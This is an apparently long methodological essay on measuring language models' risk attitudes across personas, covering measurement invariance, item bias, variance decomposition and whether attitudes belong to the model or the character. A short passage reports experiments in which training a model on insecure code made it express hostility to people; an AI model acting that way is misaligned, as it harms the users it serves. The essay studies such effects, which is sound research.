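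Liu and colleagues used the gambles to estimate the parameters of prospect theory, a model of how people value gains and losses. The theory gives a gain of x dollars the value x^α. An α below 1 means each extra dollar adds less value than the last, which makes an agent risk-averse about gains, and an α above 1 makes it risk-seeking. If we ignore the theory's adjustment for how people perceive probabilities, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 100 × 0.5^(1/α) dollars. That is $42 for an α of 0.8, $50 for 1 and $56 for 1.2.

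| Model and measure | Male personas | Female personas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B: labelled risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% |
| Llama-3-8B: dollars in the stock fund | 6.33 | 5.11 |
| Llama-3-8B: α | 1.218 | 1.219 |
| OLMo-2-7B: labelled risk-averse | 16.0% | 90.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B: dollars in the stock fund | 7.13 | 6.50 |
| OLMo-2-7B: α | 1.005 | 1.005 |

The gap between male and female personas is very large in the labels, modest in the investments and absent from the gambles. How much a persona's gender appears to affect risk attitude therefore depends on which of the three instruments is used.

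This is consistent with an echo, but Liu and colleagues suggest that the models can't handle the more complex task, which would also produce similar answers for every persona. The three instruments also differ in that the model plays the role in two of them, while labelling a person requires giving an opinion about that person.

The personas also differ in more than gender. Another model wrote the descriptions. The published example is a male software engineer who follows the stock market and is interested in day trading. If such hobbies appear more often in the men's descriptions, the gap may reflect hobbies rather than gender. Changing only the name and pronouns in a description would isolate gender. Liu and colleagues compared group averages and did not test invariance.

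They regard the labels as consistent with research on people, but that depends on which research is used. *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes* combines 54 replications of Holt and Laury's price list, covering about 7,000 subjects. Gender differences appeared in fewer than 10% of the studies and were negligible in the pooled data. The paper also finds that the size of the difference depends on the task. The gap of 70 percentage points in the labels is therefore more likely a stereotype than an accurate picture of people, and the absence of a gap in the gambles is less clearly a mistake.

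Liu and colleagues then trained models to prefer statements that match a persona's risk attitude. In the first version of the paper, the attitudes came from the labelling task, so the training could pass any stereotype in the labels on to other tasks. In the published version, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that this kind of training improved the parameters that concern losses. Training can therefore partly change how a persona affects a model's choices between gambles.

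### Personas that don't mention risk

An echo is less likely if the persona text shares nothing with the test. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) changed only the adjectives in the system prompt that describe one of the Big Five traits, at several intensities from 1 to 9. They asked the model for the smallest sure amount it would accept in place of each of 56 gambles, and repeated this 15 times. More open people tend to take more risks for gains. The table shows the correlation between the level of openness in the prompt and α.

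| Model | Correlation of openness with α | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.41 | Yes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | No |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 | No |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.17 | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33 | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.51 | Yes |

So a personality description that doesn't mention money can still change answers about money. This is some evidence that not all persona effects are echoes of the description, although stating an acceptable amount is closer to a self-report than making repeated choices is. In smaller open models, as described in the previous section, steering with trait descriptions changed self-reports but not behaviour in games.

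The correlations measure how consistently α rises or falls with openness, not how much it changes. Claude 3 Sonnet went from risk-averse at low openness to risk-seeking at high openness. GPT-4o remained risk-averse about gains at every openness level, despite its higher correlation.

For comparisons between models, the most important result is that the same adjectives made GPT-4o bolder and Gemini 1.5 Flash more cautious. Researchers therefore can't assume that a persona prompt affects two models' attitudes in the same way. If they use prompts to create variation and responses to an item change differently in two models, the difference may come from how each model interprets the character rather than from unequal loadings.

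GPT-4 Turbo's results suggest that the wording sometimes matters more than the trait. Its α followed the human pattern between levels 1 and 3 and between levels 5 and 9, but not across the two ranges. The prompts use the same adjectives within each range, changing only their strength, but switch to the opposite adjectives between ranges, for example from socially conservative to socially progressive.

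A persona may also change what the gambles measure. One adjective pair in the study is intelligent and unintelligent, which psychologists usually count under openness. A model may play an unintelligent character as someone who is bad at arithmetic, and the gambles would then partly measure the character's competence. Hartley and colleagues estimated parameters for each persona but did not test invariance.

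Researchers can compare demographic personas with the people they imitate. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the city, age, gender, education and income of 1,307 people who had chosen between lotteries in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. The Nanjing lotteries have the same payoffs as Holt and Laury's list. Both models were more risk-averse than the people they imitated, and o1-mini's choices were closer to the human ones.

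Song and colleagues also translated the prompts for Hong Kong and Nanjing into Chinese, and both models' choices then moved further from those of the real respondents. The persona describes the same person in both languages, so this change is hard to explain as a difference in attitude. Either the task works differently in Chinese or the model plays a different character. An invariance test between the languages could help distinguish these explanations, but Song and colleagues estimated only the degree of risk aversion. Some of their groups of personas also vary too little for such a test. The 101 people in the Dhaka sample were mainly taxi drivers and all men without a degree, so their descriptions differed mostly in age.

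### System prompts without a character

The prompt in Song and colleagues' study combines a description of a person with an instruction to compare the expected income with the potential risks. Instructions about how to decide can have effects of their own. Bini, Cong and colleagues found that prompting language models to make rational decisions reduces their biases.

An instruction of this kind can make a model look risk-neutral in a lottery test, as can a prompt that states the expected value. If one persona prompt contains the instruction and another doesn't, the scores for the two personas come from different decision procedures.

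A prompt can also have little effect. Ouyang and Yun report that the caution a model learns from harmlessness training persists despite prompting. If two personas get the same score from such a model, the test may still be invariant, because the training may have kept the prompt from changing the model's risk attitude. Alternatively, the model may give the same answer to every question.

### Invariance tests between simulated men and women

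None of the risk studies above tested invariance between personas. The nearest direct tests use questionnaires on other topics. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o-mini play about 300 British people in each of four studies. The prompts gave each character's age and gender and, in all but the second study, ethnicity. The paper then compared the simulated men with the simulated women in a multi-group factor analysis. The table shows the CFI at each level of invariance.

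| Questionnaire | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing climate change | 0.827 | about 0.82 | 0.640 | 0.554 |
| Confidence with information technology | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Anxiety about AI | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.965 |

On the technology questionnaire, the CFI fell by 0.021 when the intercepts were constrained to be equal between the sexes, about twice the limit of 0.010 that Cipriani and colleagues had set. The RMSEA, calculated with the usual formula, rose by about 0.014, just within their limit of 0.015. They required both criteria to hold, so scalar invariance failed by their own rule, although they describe invariance between the sexes as supported.

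Constraining the loadings to be equal hardly changed the CFI, so they were almost certainly not the problem. GPT-4o-mini seems to answer particular items differently for men and women even when their overall confidence is the same. For example, it may associate some technical tasks with men. A risk questionnaire could easily have the same problem if a model associates only the betting items with men.

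The climate questionnaire did worse. Its CFI was already too low at the configural level, and it fell by about 0.18 at the scalar step, which clearly shows that the intercepts differ.

The two questionnaires about AI passed at every level, but this was an easier test for them because Cipriani and colleagues had built both by factor-analysing GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers and keeping the items that fitted. A questionnaire will also pass a test between personas if the difference between them doesn't affect the model's answers. If "man" and "woman" had no effect, dividing the characters by gender would be like dividing them at random, and the items would work the same way in both halves.

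Invariance between personas doesn't make their answers comparable with people's. Cipriani and colleagues also compared the simulated answers with those of real respondents. For the technology questionnaire, the CFI fell from 0.953 to 0.937 at the metric step and 0.906 at the scalar step. Strict invariance failed for all four questionnaires.

A second study, *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference paper from April 2026, looked for DIF in a depression questionnaire by having GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answer as people from different demographic groups. It used a version of item response theory for items with more than two possible answers. Some items worked differently for simulated men and women, but the pattern didn't match human data. Researchers therefore can't use an item's behaviour in people to predict whether it will work differently between personas.

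The paper suggests that chance differences between samples may explain more of this DIF than the wording of the items does. The depression scale has 20 items, so testing each at the 5% level would flag one on average even if none had DIF. A finding like this needs to be checked in a second sample of personas before anyone removes an item because of it.

### Question order and scatter between personas

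Personas can also differ in how much their answers vary. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered the questions in 250 different orders, one after another in the same conversation. The temperature was zero, so random word choice could not cause the variation.

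Larger models varied less, but even above 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. If a researcher tests two personas once each, with the questions in different random orders, and each answer has a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between the personas' answers will have a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42. The two personas would differ by more than 0.42 points on roughly a third of the items because of question order alone. Using the same order for both may cancel part of this effect, but only if the order affects both personas alike.

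Playing a Buddhist monk made the model's answers less variable than the default assistant's, and playing a person with schizophrenia made them more variable, so strict invariance would probably fail between these two personas.

More detailed persona instructions didn't reliably reduce the variation, and neither did rewriting the questions to suit language models. These results concern personality, and Tosato and colleagues didn't run a factor analysis to test invariance. Still, they are a reason to test each persona in a risk study with many question orders, because a difference that appears in only one order could come from the order rather than the persona.

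### Items that share no content with the prompt

If every item mentions caution, an invariance test will miss an echo, just as it misses a response bias that moves every answer together. The test needs some items that the model can't answer by repeating the prompt. The change in the average answer to item i from one persona to another is then

Δ_i = λ_i δ + o_i e

Here λ_i is the loading of item i, δ is the change in attitude, and e is the echo. The overlap o_i is 1 if item i shares content with the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. The items without overlap determine δ, and the rest then determine e.

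Suppose all items have a loading of 0.8, and a "cautious investor" prompt lowers the answers by 0.4 points on items without overlap and by 2.0 points on items with it. The change in attitude is −0.4/0.8 = −0.5. This accounts for 0.4 of the 2.0 points on the overlapping items, and the other 1.6 are echo. A researcher who used only the overlapping items would estimate the change in attitude as −2.0/0.8 = −2.5, which is five times too large. The calculation assumes that the researcher knows the loadings from other data and that they are the same for both personas.

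An item for testing a cautious investor persona works better if it stays within finance but avoids the wording of the persona prompt. A question about skydiving would avoid that wording, but a cautious investor may well enjoy skydiving, because people's willingness to take risks varies a great deal between domains. The model could instead choose between one fund that returned 4%, 5% and 6% in the last three years and another that returned −10%, 5% and 20%. Both average 5%, and the question never mentions risk, safety or caution. To choose the first fund because of the persona, the model has to apply the character's caution to the numbers.

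Two more personas strengthen the check. The first is a librarian who catalogues books on cautious investing. This description includes the word "cautious" but doesn't say that the librarian is cautious, so if it lowers the questionnaire score as much as the cautious investor persona does, the model is reacting to the word. The second is an investor who always arrives at the station an hour early, which conveys caution without using the word.

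*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), an early precedent, found that prompts describing a personality also changed the social media posts a model wrote. But a model can repeat a prompt's adjectives in a post almost as easily as in a questionnaire answer. Hartley and colleagues' gambles about money are less directly related to the personality adjectives they used.

Asking a model whether the persona influenced it is an unreliable way to find out. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026), models often changed which decision they supported when only the genders of the people in a scenario were swapped, but reported that gender had no influence.

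If the fund choices don't change, the prompt may have had no effect on the attitude, or the model may be unable to use the numbers. A prompt that explicitly tells the model to choose the fund with the steadier returns can distinguish these cases. If the model follows it, the items can detect a change, and the lack of a persona effect is evidence that the persona didn't change the attitude. Liu and colleagues included no such control with their gambles, so it is unclear why they found no gender gap.

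## Whether the attitude belongs to the model or to the character

A bank that has tested a model with its pensioner persona may later replace the model and keep the persona, or keep the model and rewrite the persona. If the risk attitude belongs to the trained model, the bank needs a new test only when it changes models. If the attitude belongs to the character, the old risk score should still apply to a new model given the same persona prompt.

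### Four answers

On the model view, training gives a model an attitude to risk that it keeps in whatever role it plays. The best evidence that trained preferences can extend beyond the assistant's replies comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promises a harmless maths task if a coin lands heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, although the words were the user's. The preference for the better task held across 50 versions of the message. The base model (the network before post-training) usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The experiment tested preferences between tasks, but an attitude to risk could extend beyond the assistant's replies in the same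 way.

The character view goes back to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), which distinguishes the simulator, the network that predicts text, from the characters it simulates. On their account, only a character can appear to have beliefs or preferences, and the simulator has none of its own. They conclude that a chat assistant is "role-play all the way down". In their example, a model playing twenty questions has supposedly "thought of" an object, but it sometimes names a different one if the user regenerates its final answer. This happens because it never settled on an object and only produced replies that fitted its earlier ones. By the same reasoning, a model may not settle on a risk attitude before the conversation shows what kind of character is speaking.

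Marks and colleagues at Anthropic similarly propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. In the version closest to the character view, the network is like a simulation engine with no purpose of its own, and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation.

On the joint view, an attitude exists only once both the model and the character are specified. A prompt that describes a "cautious investor" doesn't specify how cautious, so each model fills in the rest from what it has learned. This would explain why the same personality adjectives made GPT-4o bolder and Gemini 1.5 Flash more cautious. Marks and colleagues also discuss a possible "router", a simple mechanism that post-training might create for choosing which character speaks. If the router chose a more careful character when the sums were large,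 the system would become more cautious even if no single character changed its attitude.

The no-attitude view holds that current scores don't measure anything that could belong to a model or a character. Some scores may come from response bias, and newer models may have stable scores because they calculate expected value rather than because they have a trait. Studies of personality also support this view. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), a prompt for an agreeable persona strongly raised self-reported agreeableness, but the models' behaviour in later tasks mostly didn't reveal whether they had received it.

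### Dividing a score into parts

Researchers can turn much of this dispute into a measurement by having several models play the same personas and answer the same items several times. Each answer then has the following parts:

Y_mpir = μ + M_m + P_p + I_i + MP_mp + MI_mi + PI_pi + MPI_mpi + ε_mpir

Y_mpir is the answer of model m, playing persona p, to item i in run r, scored so that a higher number means more willingness to take risks. The overall mean is μ. M_m is how far the model's average is from μ, and P_p and I_i are the same for the persona and the item. MP_mp is how far a model's average score in one persona differs from μ + M_m + P_p. MI_mi and PI_pi are the corresponding differences for a model or a persona on one item, such as a poker player's unusual answers about betting. MPI_mpi is the part of a reaction specific to one combination of model, persona and item, and ε_mpir is variation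 between runs.

The repeated runs are necessary. With one answer per combination, nobody can separate MPI from ε. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a survey of people, where the remainder from a single session mixes a person's distinctive reaction to an item with the noise of that day. For repeated calls, *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses the intraclass correlation:

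ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

σ²_between is the variance between personas, and σ²_within is the variance between repeated calls for the same persona. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the ICC is 0.9, so the differences between personas are highly repeatable. They could still be repeatable response habits.

The four views predict different patterns:

| View | Model effect (M) | Persona effect (P) | Model-by-persona effect (MP) |
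|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Large | Any size | Small |
| Character | Small in assigned personas | Large | Mainly in the default role |
| Joint | Any size | Any size | Large in assigned personas too |
| No attitude | Depends on keying, labels or format | Depends on keying, labels or format | Depends on keying, labels or format |

The model view is compatible with personas having a large effect, because a cautious model can play a gambler while still making him more careful than another model would. The character view predicts that models will differ in their default roles because each developer trains its own default character, whereas an assigned persona is supposed to be the same character in every model.

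The no-attitude view is the hardest to recognise. On a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, a stable tendency to agree produces a large model effect, just as a trained attitude would. If every model calculates expected value in every role, all three effects will be close to zero.

### A one-point difference in three roles

Suppose models A and B answer a risk questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 7, first with no persona and then as a cautious character and as a bold one. The table gives A's scores, three possible sets of scores for B, and, for each set, the share of the variation in the two models' six scores that comes from each source.

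| | Default | Cautious | Bold | Model | Persona | Model by persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 2 | 6 | | | |
| B, higher in every role | 5 | 3 | 7 | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| B, higher only by default | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1% | 97% | 2% |
| B, more responsive to roles | 4 | 1 | 7 | 0% | 96% | 4% |

If B scores one point higher in every role, the difference belongs to the model, and a bank that switches from A to B should expect a bolder result with any persona. If B scores higher only in the default role, the difference belongs to the default character and disappears once the bank assigns a persona. The models may also be equal by default and differ only in how far a prompt moves them.

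The gap between the models in each role is more informative than the percentages. When B is higher only in the default role, its average over the three roles is a third of a point above A's, so the calculation gives a small model effect even though the models agree in the other two roles. The percentages also depend on which roles the researcher picks. If the cautious and bold roles moved each model by half a point instead of two, a constant one-point gap between the models would account for 60% of the variation instead of 9%.

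Extreme roles can also hide a difference between models. If both models score 1 as the cautious character and 7 as the bold one, the ends of the scale, a difference that persists across roles will seem to exist only in the default role.

Unequal intercepts would spoil the reading in every case. If the items have the same loading λ throughout, the gap in role p is

gap_p = (α_Bp − α_Ap) + λ(ξ_Bp − ξ_Ap)

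Here α is the average intercept and ξ is the attitude of each model in that role. Suppose A and B always have the same attitude, but B's default character has learned to be agreeable and answers every item one point too high. If B answers this way only in its default role, the gap between the models' scores appears only there and looks like a bolder default character. If B answers this way in all three roles, the gap appears in all three and looks like a trained attitude. An intercept difference that stays constant across roles is less of a problem, because it cancels out when researchers compare the gap across roles.

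### How large the shares have been

Published estimates differ widely on whether the model or the persona explains more of the variance. In *Stable Personas* (2026), which gave models personas of different intensities, the persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and the model for 0.3%. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran a simulated social network in which five open models took turns playing the same personas, and measured how many comments each post attracted. The model explained more of the variance than the persona, at 10.2% versus 8.6% with two models in the network and 31.7% versus 5.6% with four.

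These studies measured different things. A persona description that states how strong a trait is almost determines the answers to a questionnaire about that trait, while the number of comments depends on writing style and on how other agents react to it. The results also depend on which models are included. When Roytburg and Ippolito left out all two-model runs that included GLM-4, the model's share fell to 2.3%. Leaving out those with Magistral-Small instead raised it to 25.2%.

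A small model effect can also hide differences between models. In *Stable Personas*, the average self-report for moderate personas ranged from 15.7 for Claude to 22.1 for GPT OSS. For intense personas, Llama had the lowest average and Gemini the highest. The models' order therefore changed with the persona, but the reported components include no model-by-persona term, so this variation is counted in the remainder. *Measure what Matters* (2025) acknowledges a similar limit. It attributes about 39% of the variance in answers to the scenario and 3.7% to the persona, but treats the second figure as a lower bound because the remainder includes how particular personas react to particular scenarios.

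For risk, the nearest equivalent is the financial questionnaire that Wang and colleagues gave to six open models with a neutral, an aggressive and a cautious prompt. The prompt accounts for 78% of the variation in the 18 average scores, the model for 1%, and the combination of the two, including any error, for 21%. Each average covers 20 runs, so chance probably explains little of the 21%. Most of it arises because the prompts shifted some models' scores more than others'. The gap between scores under the aggressive and cautious prompts was 28.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but 8.4 for a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics.

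This looks more like the joint view than the model view. But the prompts set the attitude directly, so a model that follows instructions well will move further than one that doesn't, regardless of either model's own attitude. The study also used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that scored similarly under the neutral prompt, which left little room for a model effect.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

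If a risk attitude is a trained property, changing the parameters should change it more reliably than changing the prompt does. Wang and colleagues tested this by choosing a target attitude, expressed as a utility function, and generating the choices between lotteries that an agent with that attitude would make. They then put up to 40 of these choices in the prompt as examples. Adding more examples didn't improve the models' agreement with the target on new lotteries.

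Fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, worked much better. The most effective method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the target's choice more probable than the alternative. Across six models and six targets, the trained models matched 85% to 98% of the target's choices on new lotteries.

This shows that training can set a degree of risk aversion more precisely than examples in a prompt can. It doesn't show that the attitude belongs to the model and not to a character. To learn from 40 examples, a model has to infer a rule, and it may fail to do so even if a prompt can easily change its attitude. More importantly, fine-tuning can change the character too. Marks and colleagues argue that when a model learns to give a certain reply, it also learns what sort of character would give it. They cite experiments in which training a model to write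 insecure code made it express hostility to people in unrelated conversations. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, the same examples didn't have this effect, presumably because writing the code then suggested obedience instead of malice.

The character view predicts that a model trained on bold lottery choices will also become bolder in other domains. Wang and colleagues tested this with DOSPERT. The model trained towards the most risk-seeking target had the highest score for financial risk-taking, but scores in the other four domains differed much less between targets. This counts slightly against a general change of character, though many people are bold with money and careful with their health. The same model rated risks as lower than the others did, so part of its boldness may reflect a lower estimate of the danger.

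A better test would borrow from the insecure-code experiments. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same bold choices, but include in only one copy's training prompts a statement that the user has asked for bold choices. If training changes the character, the copy with the explanation should stay close to its old attitude by default. If training makes bold choices more likely in any context, the explanation should make little difference. Researchers could then test both copies in several assigned personas to see whether the change appears in every role, as the model view predicts.

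### The same gamble for three beneficiaries

Mikaelson and colleagues kept the role the same and changed who would receive the tokens. On behalf of themselves, a person, or another AI system, nine models chose between sure amounts and the 20-token gamble. In the last two cases, the prompt asked them to estimate what the recipient would prefer. The table gives the certainty equivalents, where 9.50 counts as risk-neutral.

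| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The other three models stayed between 9.46 and 9.64 throughout. Across all nine models, about 40% of the variation in these figures comes from the model, 27% from the beneficiary, and 32% from the combination of the two. The last share includes estimation error. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that whether the beneficiary matters is a property of the model.

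That describes the pattern fairly but doesn't settle whether the attitude belongs to the model or to the character. The model answers as its default character in all three conditions, so changing the recipient doesn't change the persona. Opus 5's figure of 7.98 may be its estimate of how cautious people are, and its own attitude may be closer to the 9.10 it chose for itself. But a careful character would also handle other people's tokens more cautiously than its own, so the character view can explain Opus 5's figures just as well. GPT-5.6's three identical figures fit either a model that calculates expected value whoever benefits or a default character that is risk-neutral on everyone's behalf. A single number can't describe Opus 5, Kimi K3 or Llama 4 Maverick, because each treated all three recipients differently.

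The study also linked the tokens to consequences. Each token was worth $10 to a person, while more tokens gave an AI system more computing power or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour. Mikaelson and colleagues report that the effects of beneficiary and consequence add up without interacting. For example, Gemini moved 0.39 tokens towards caution when the tokens went to a person and another 0.67 when they became money, for a total of 1.06. But these steps are consecutive, so they would add up to the total even if the effects interacted. Testing for an interaction requires a condition in which the model itself receives money, which the study did not include.

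An interaction between recipient and stakes appeared where the design allowed one. Claude Sonnet 5 was equally cautious for itself and another AI when the tokens had no consequence, but 0.22 tokens more cautious for the other AI when the tokens determined its computing power. The difference is statistically reliable but small, since the ladder's steps are one token each.

Claude Opus 5.5 refused every call in which it was asked to decide on its own behalf, even when the tokens had no consequence, and 69% of those in which it was asked to decide for a person. If a separate safety filter produced these refusals, they belong to the product that Anthropic runs, not to the trained network or the character it plays.

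### The default assistant as a character

The default assistant is also a character that developers shape on purpose, so a score measured without a persona may not be the model's own attitude. According to Anthropic's short summary of the *persona selection model*, the company trains Claude to respond warmly and to have good character, although human-like behaviour seems to appear even without such training. Laboratories also often make small changes to these personalities over time that public tests don't highlight, according to RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*. A default risk score may therefore become outdated even if the product's name stays the same.

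In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located this character inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model answer 240 questions in up to 275 roles, recorded its average internal activations in each role, and looked for the directions along which these averages varied most. The main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay almost at the professional end, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On the other main directions, it was nearer the middle.

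The default character is therefore an unusual role among many, not a neutral point between them. It also differs between models. Gemma's was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, and Llama's to strategic and patient. Qwen's was among the furthest from impulsive. These traits are not measures of risk attitude, but they could easily make a default character cautious.

Assigning a persona doesn't entirely remove the default character. For roles close to the assistant, such as a lawyer, the models would typically still describe themselves as AI systems while giving the advice a lawyer might give. If two models only partly adopt the role of a "cautious investor" in this way, a difference between their default characters will persist in the role. A one-point gap between them in every role could then come from their default characters rather than from anything deeper in the models.

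Lu and colleagues steered the activations away from the assistant's end, which made the models more likely to adopt a role fully. Repeating a risk test with and without this steering would help separate the two explanations. If the gap in the assigned roles shrinks as the models adopt them more fully, it probably came from the default characters. However, strong steering often produced a mystical, theatrical way of speaking, which could change how the test items work.

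A model can also drift from its default character during a conversation. Coding and how-to questions kept the models close to it, while emotional users and requests to reflect on the model's own workings moved them away. A long interview about a model's attitudes may therefore measure a somewhat different character than a set of lottery choices does.

### Whether base models help

Using a base model doesn't avoid this problem, even though it has had no post-training that could give it an assistant character. A base model can only continue text, and any text suggests someone who might have written it. A risk questionnaire could be part of a psychology study, a financial adviser's form or a story, and the model will answer as whoever seems likely to be filling it in. Shanahan and colleagues deny that a base model has any true voice for a researcher to find.

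A base model may also already have some of the assistant's character. Its training text may contain many conversations with earlier chatbots, and Marks and colleagues think these conversations influence the characters that current assistants show. Lu and colleagues also found almost the same main direction in the base version of Gemma, where it promoted helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. But they mapped the base model's roles using text that the post-trained version had written, so some of the similarity may come from that text.

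Base models are more useful for showing what post-training changed, as in the coin-flip experiment. Wang and colleagues tested two base models and their post-trained versions, so their scores allow the same comparison for risk. The table shows how many points higher or lower each post-trained version scored than its base model on the financial questionnaire.

| Post-trained minus base version | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt | Cautious prompt |
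|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.1 | +11.0 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −4.2 | +6.4 | −2.0 |

After post-training, both models were slightly more cautious under the neutral prompt and much bolder when the prompt asked for boldness. Post-training seems to have changed how strongly they respond to a prompt more than it changed a fixed level of caution, since every figure would be negative if it had simply made them more cautious.

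This comparison also depends on invariance, which there is some reason to doubt. The best-fitting utility function predicted 94% of the post-trained Llama's lottery choices but only 70% of its base version's. For Qwen, the figures were 83% and 75%. If the base versions also answer the questionnaire less consistently, noise will pull their scores towards the middle under every prompt. The cautious and aggressive prompts would then seem to affect the base versions less than the post-trained ones, even if they changed the attitudes of both equally.

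## How to run a comparison, and what to do when invariance fails

A bank that wants to know whether model B takes more risks than model A can't run the standard invariance test, because two models are only two respondents. But it can design the comparison to expose the most likely errors, and then claim only what the results support.

### The claim and the respondent

The bank should first state its claim, because different claims require different kinds of invariance.

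| Claim | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a difference | B's attitude is 0.3 points bolder than A's | Equal loadings and intercepts in A and B |
| Ranking | B is bolder than A | A gap too large for unequal intercepts to explain |
| Change in one model | A new system prompt makes A more cautious | Equal loadings and intercepts in A under both prompts |
| Difference between changes | The new prompt affects B more than A | Equal loadings throughout, and intercepts that the prompt doesn't change |

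Next, the bank has to decide what counts as a respondent. Sühr and colleagues say in their 2026 position paper that researchers shouldn't make this choice ad hoc, because it determines the population for which they calibrate a test. When the bank is deciding what to buy, the sensible respondent is the product as the bank will run it, including the model version, system prompt, persona and any safety filter. A claim about a kind of model, such as open models in general, needs many models as respondents, preferably from many model families.

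### Keying, option order, perceived risk and refusals

Half of the questionnaire items should be reverse-keyed, and every lottery should appear in both orders and with the labels swapped. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier method for questionnaires: keeping the wording of the items but reversing the response scale on half of them. A model that tends to pick high numbers would then agree with one half and disagree with the other. Nobody has tested reversing the scale on only half of the items yet, but reversing it on every item didn't solve the problem.

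Each model should also rate how risky each option in the bank is, in a separate conversation from its choice so that neither answer influences the other. These ratings need balancing too, for example by asking in half of the cases how safe the option is. For choices set in a scenario, a baseline with only the numbers helps separate the effect of the story from that of the payoffs.

Refusal rates vary widely between studies. Contreras reports that *AIPsychoBench* (2025), which tested models in eight languages, found refusal rates near 30% on human questionnaires. In his own study, 25 models also answered a human personality inventory, and none refused more than 0.1% of the time. Refusal rates therefore seem to depend heavily on the models and the prompt.

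Common ways of handling refusals can bias the scores. Sühr and colleagues recorded GPT-4's refusals as "Neutral; no opinion", which makes a model that often refuses look moderate. *AIPsychoBench* adds a short role-playing prompt to get more answers, but the answers then come from a character instead of the default assistant. It is safer to report the refusal rate for every item and calculate the score twice, counting refusals first as the most cautious answer and then as the boldest. If a model refuses an item with a scale from 1 to 7 in 10% of runs, the two averages for that item will differ by 0.6 points.

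### Ten items and a gap of 0.30

Suppose models A and B answer a ten-item risk scale, and B's average is 0.30 points higher after reverse-scoring. All items have the same loading, and the bank has used enough runs to make chance differences negligible. B scores 0.15 points higher on each of items 1 to 8, 1.05 higher on item 9 and 0.75 higher on item 10.

The obvious interpretation is that B's bolder attitude adds 0.15 points to every answer, and that DIF adds a further 0.9 points to item 9 and 0.6 to item 10. This DIF raises B's average by (0.9 + 0.6)/10 = 0.15 points, half of the gap. The other half is a difference in attitude.

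This reasoning is circular. The DIF of an item is its gap minus the part of the gap that comes from attitude, so the bank can't calculate the 0.9 without first assuming that attitude contributes 0.15. That figure comes from the other eight items and is correct only if they are sound. There are ten observed gaps but eleven unknowns, namely the ten DIF values and the difference in attitude. Several different assumptions therefore fit the same data perfectly:

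| Assumption | Points due to attitude | DIF of items 1 to 8 | DIF of item 9 | DIF of item 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to 8 are sound | 0.15 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| The attitudes are equal | 0 | 0.15 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| DIF cancels out over the scale | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Item 10 is sound | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

Changing the items can resolve this, but more runs can't. Suppose item 9 is about betting a day's income. The bank could rewrite it as an investment with the same stakes and odds. If the gap between the models falls from 1.05 to 0.15, the models differ in how they respond to betting, and the bank has evidence of DIF that doesn't depend on the other items. Sühr and colleagues consider such experiments a major advantage of testing AI systems, because researchers can change one feature of a test and give it again to the same model, which has no memory of the first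 attempt.

### Anchor items and partial invariance

Researchers assume that some items, called anchors, are free of DIF. They shift one group's scale until the anchors match in both groups, then check whether the other items match too. *Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) explains that the shift is necessary because attitude has no natural zero point.

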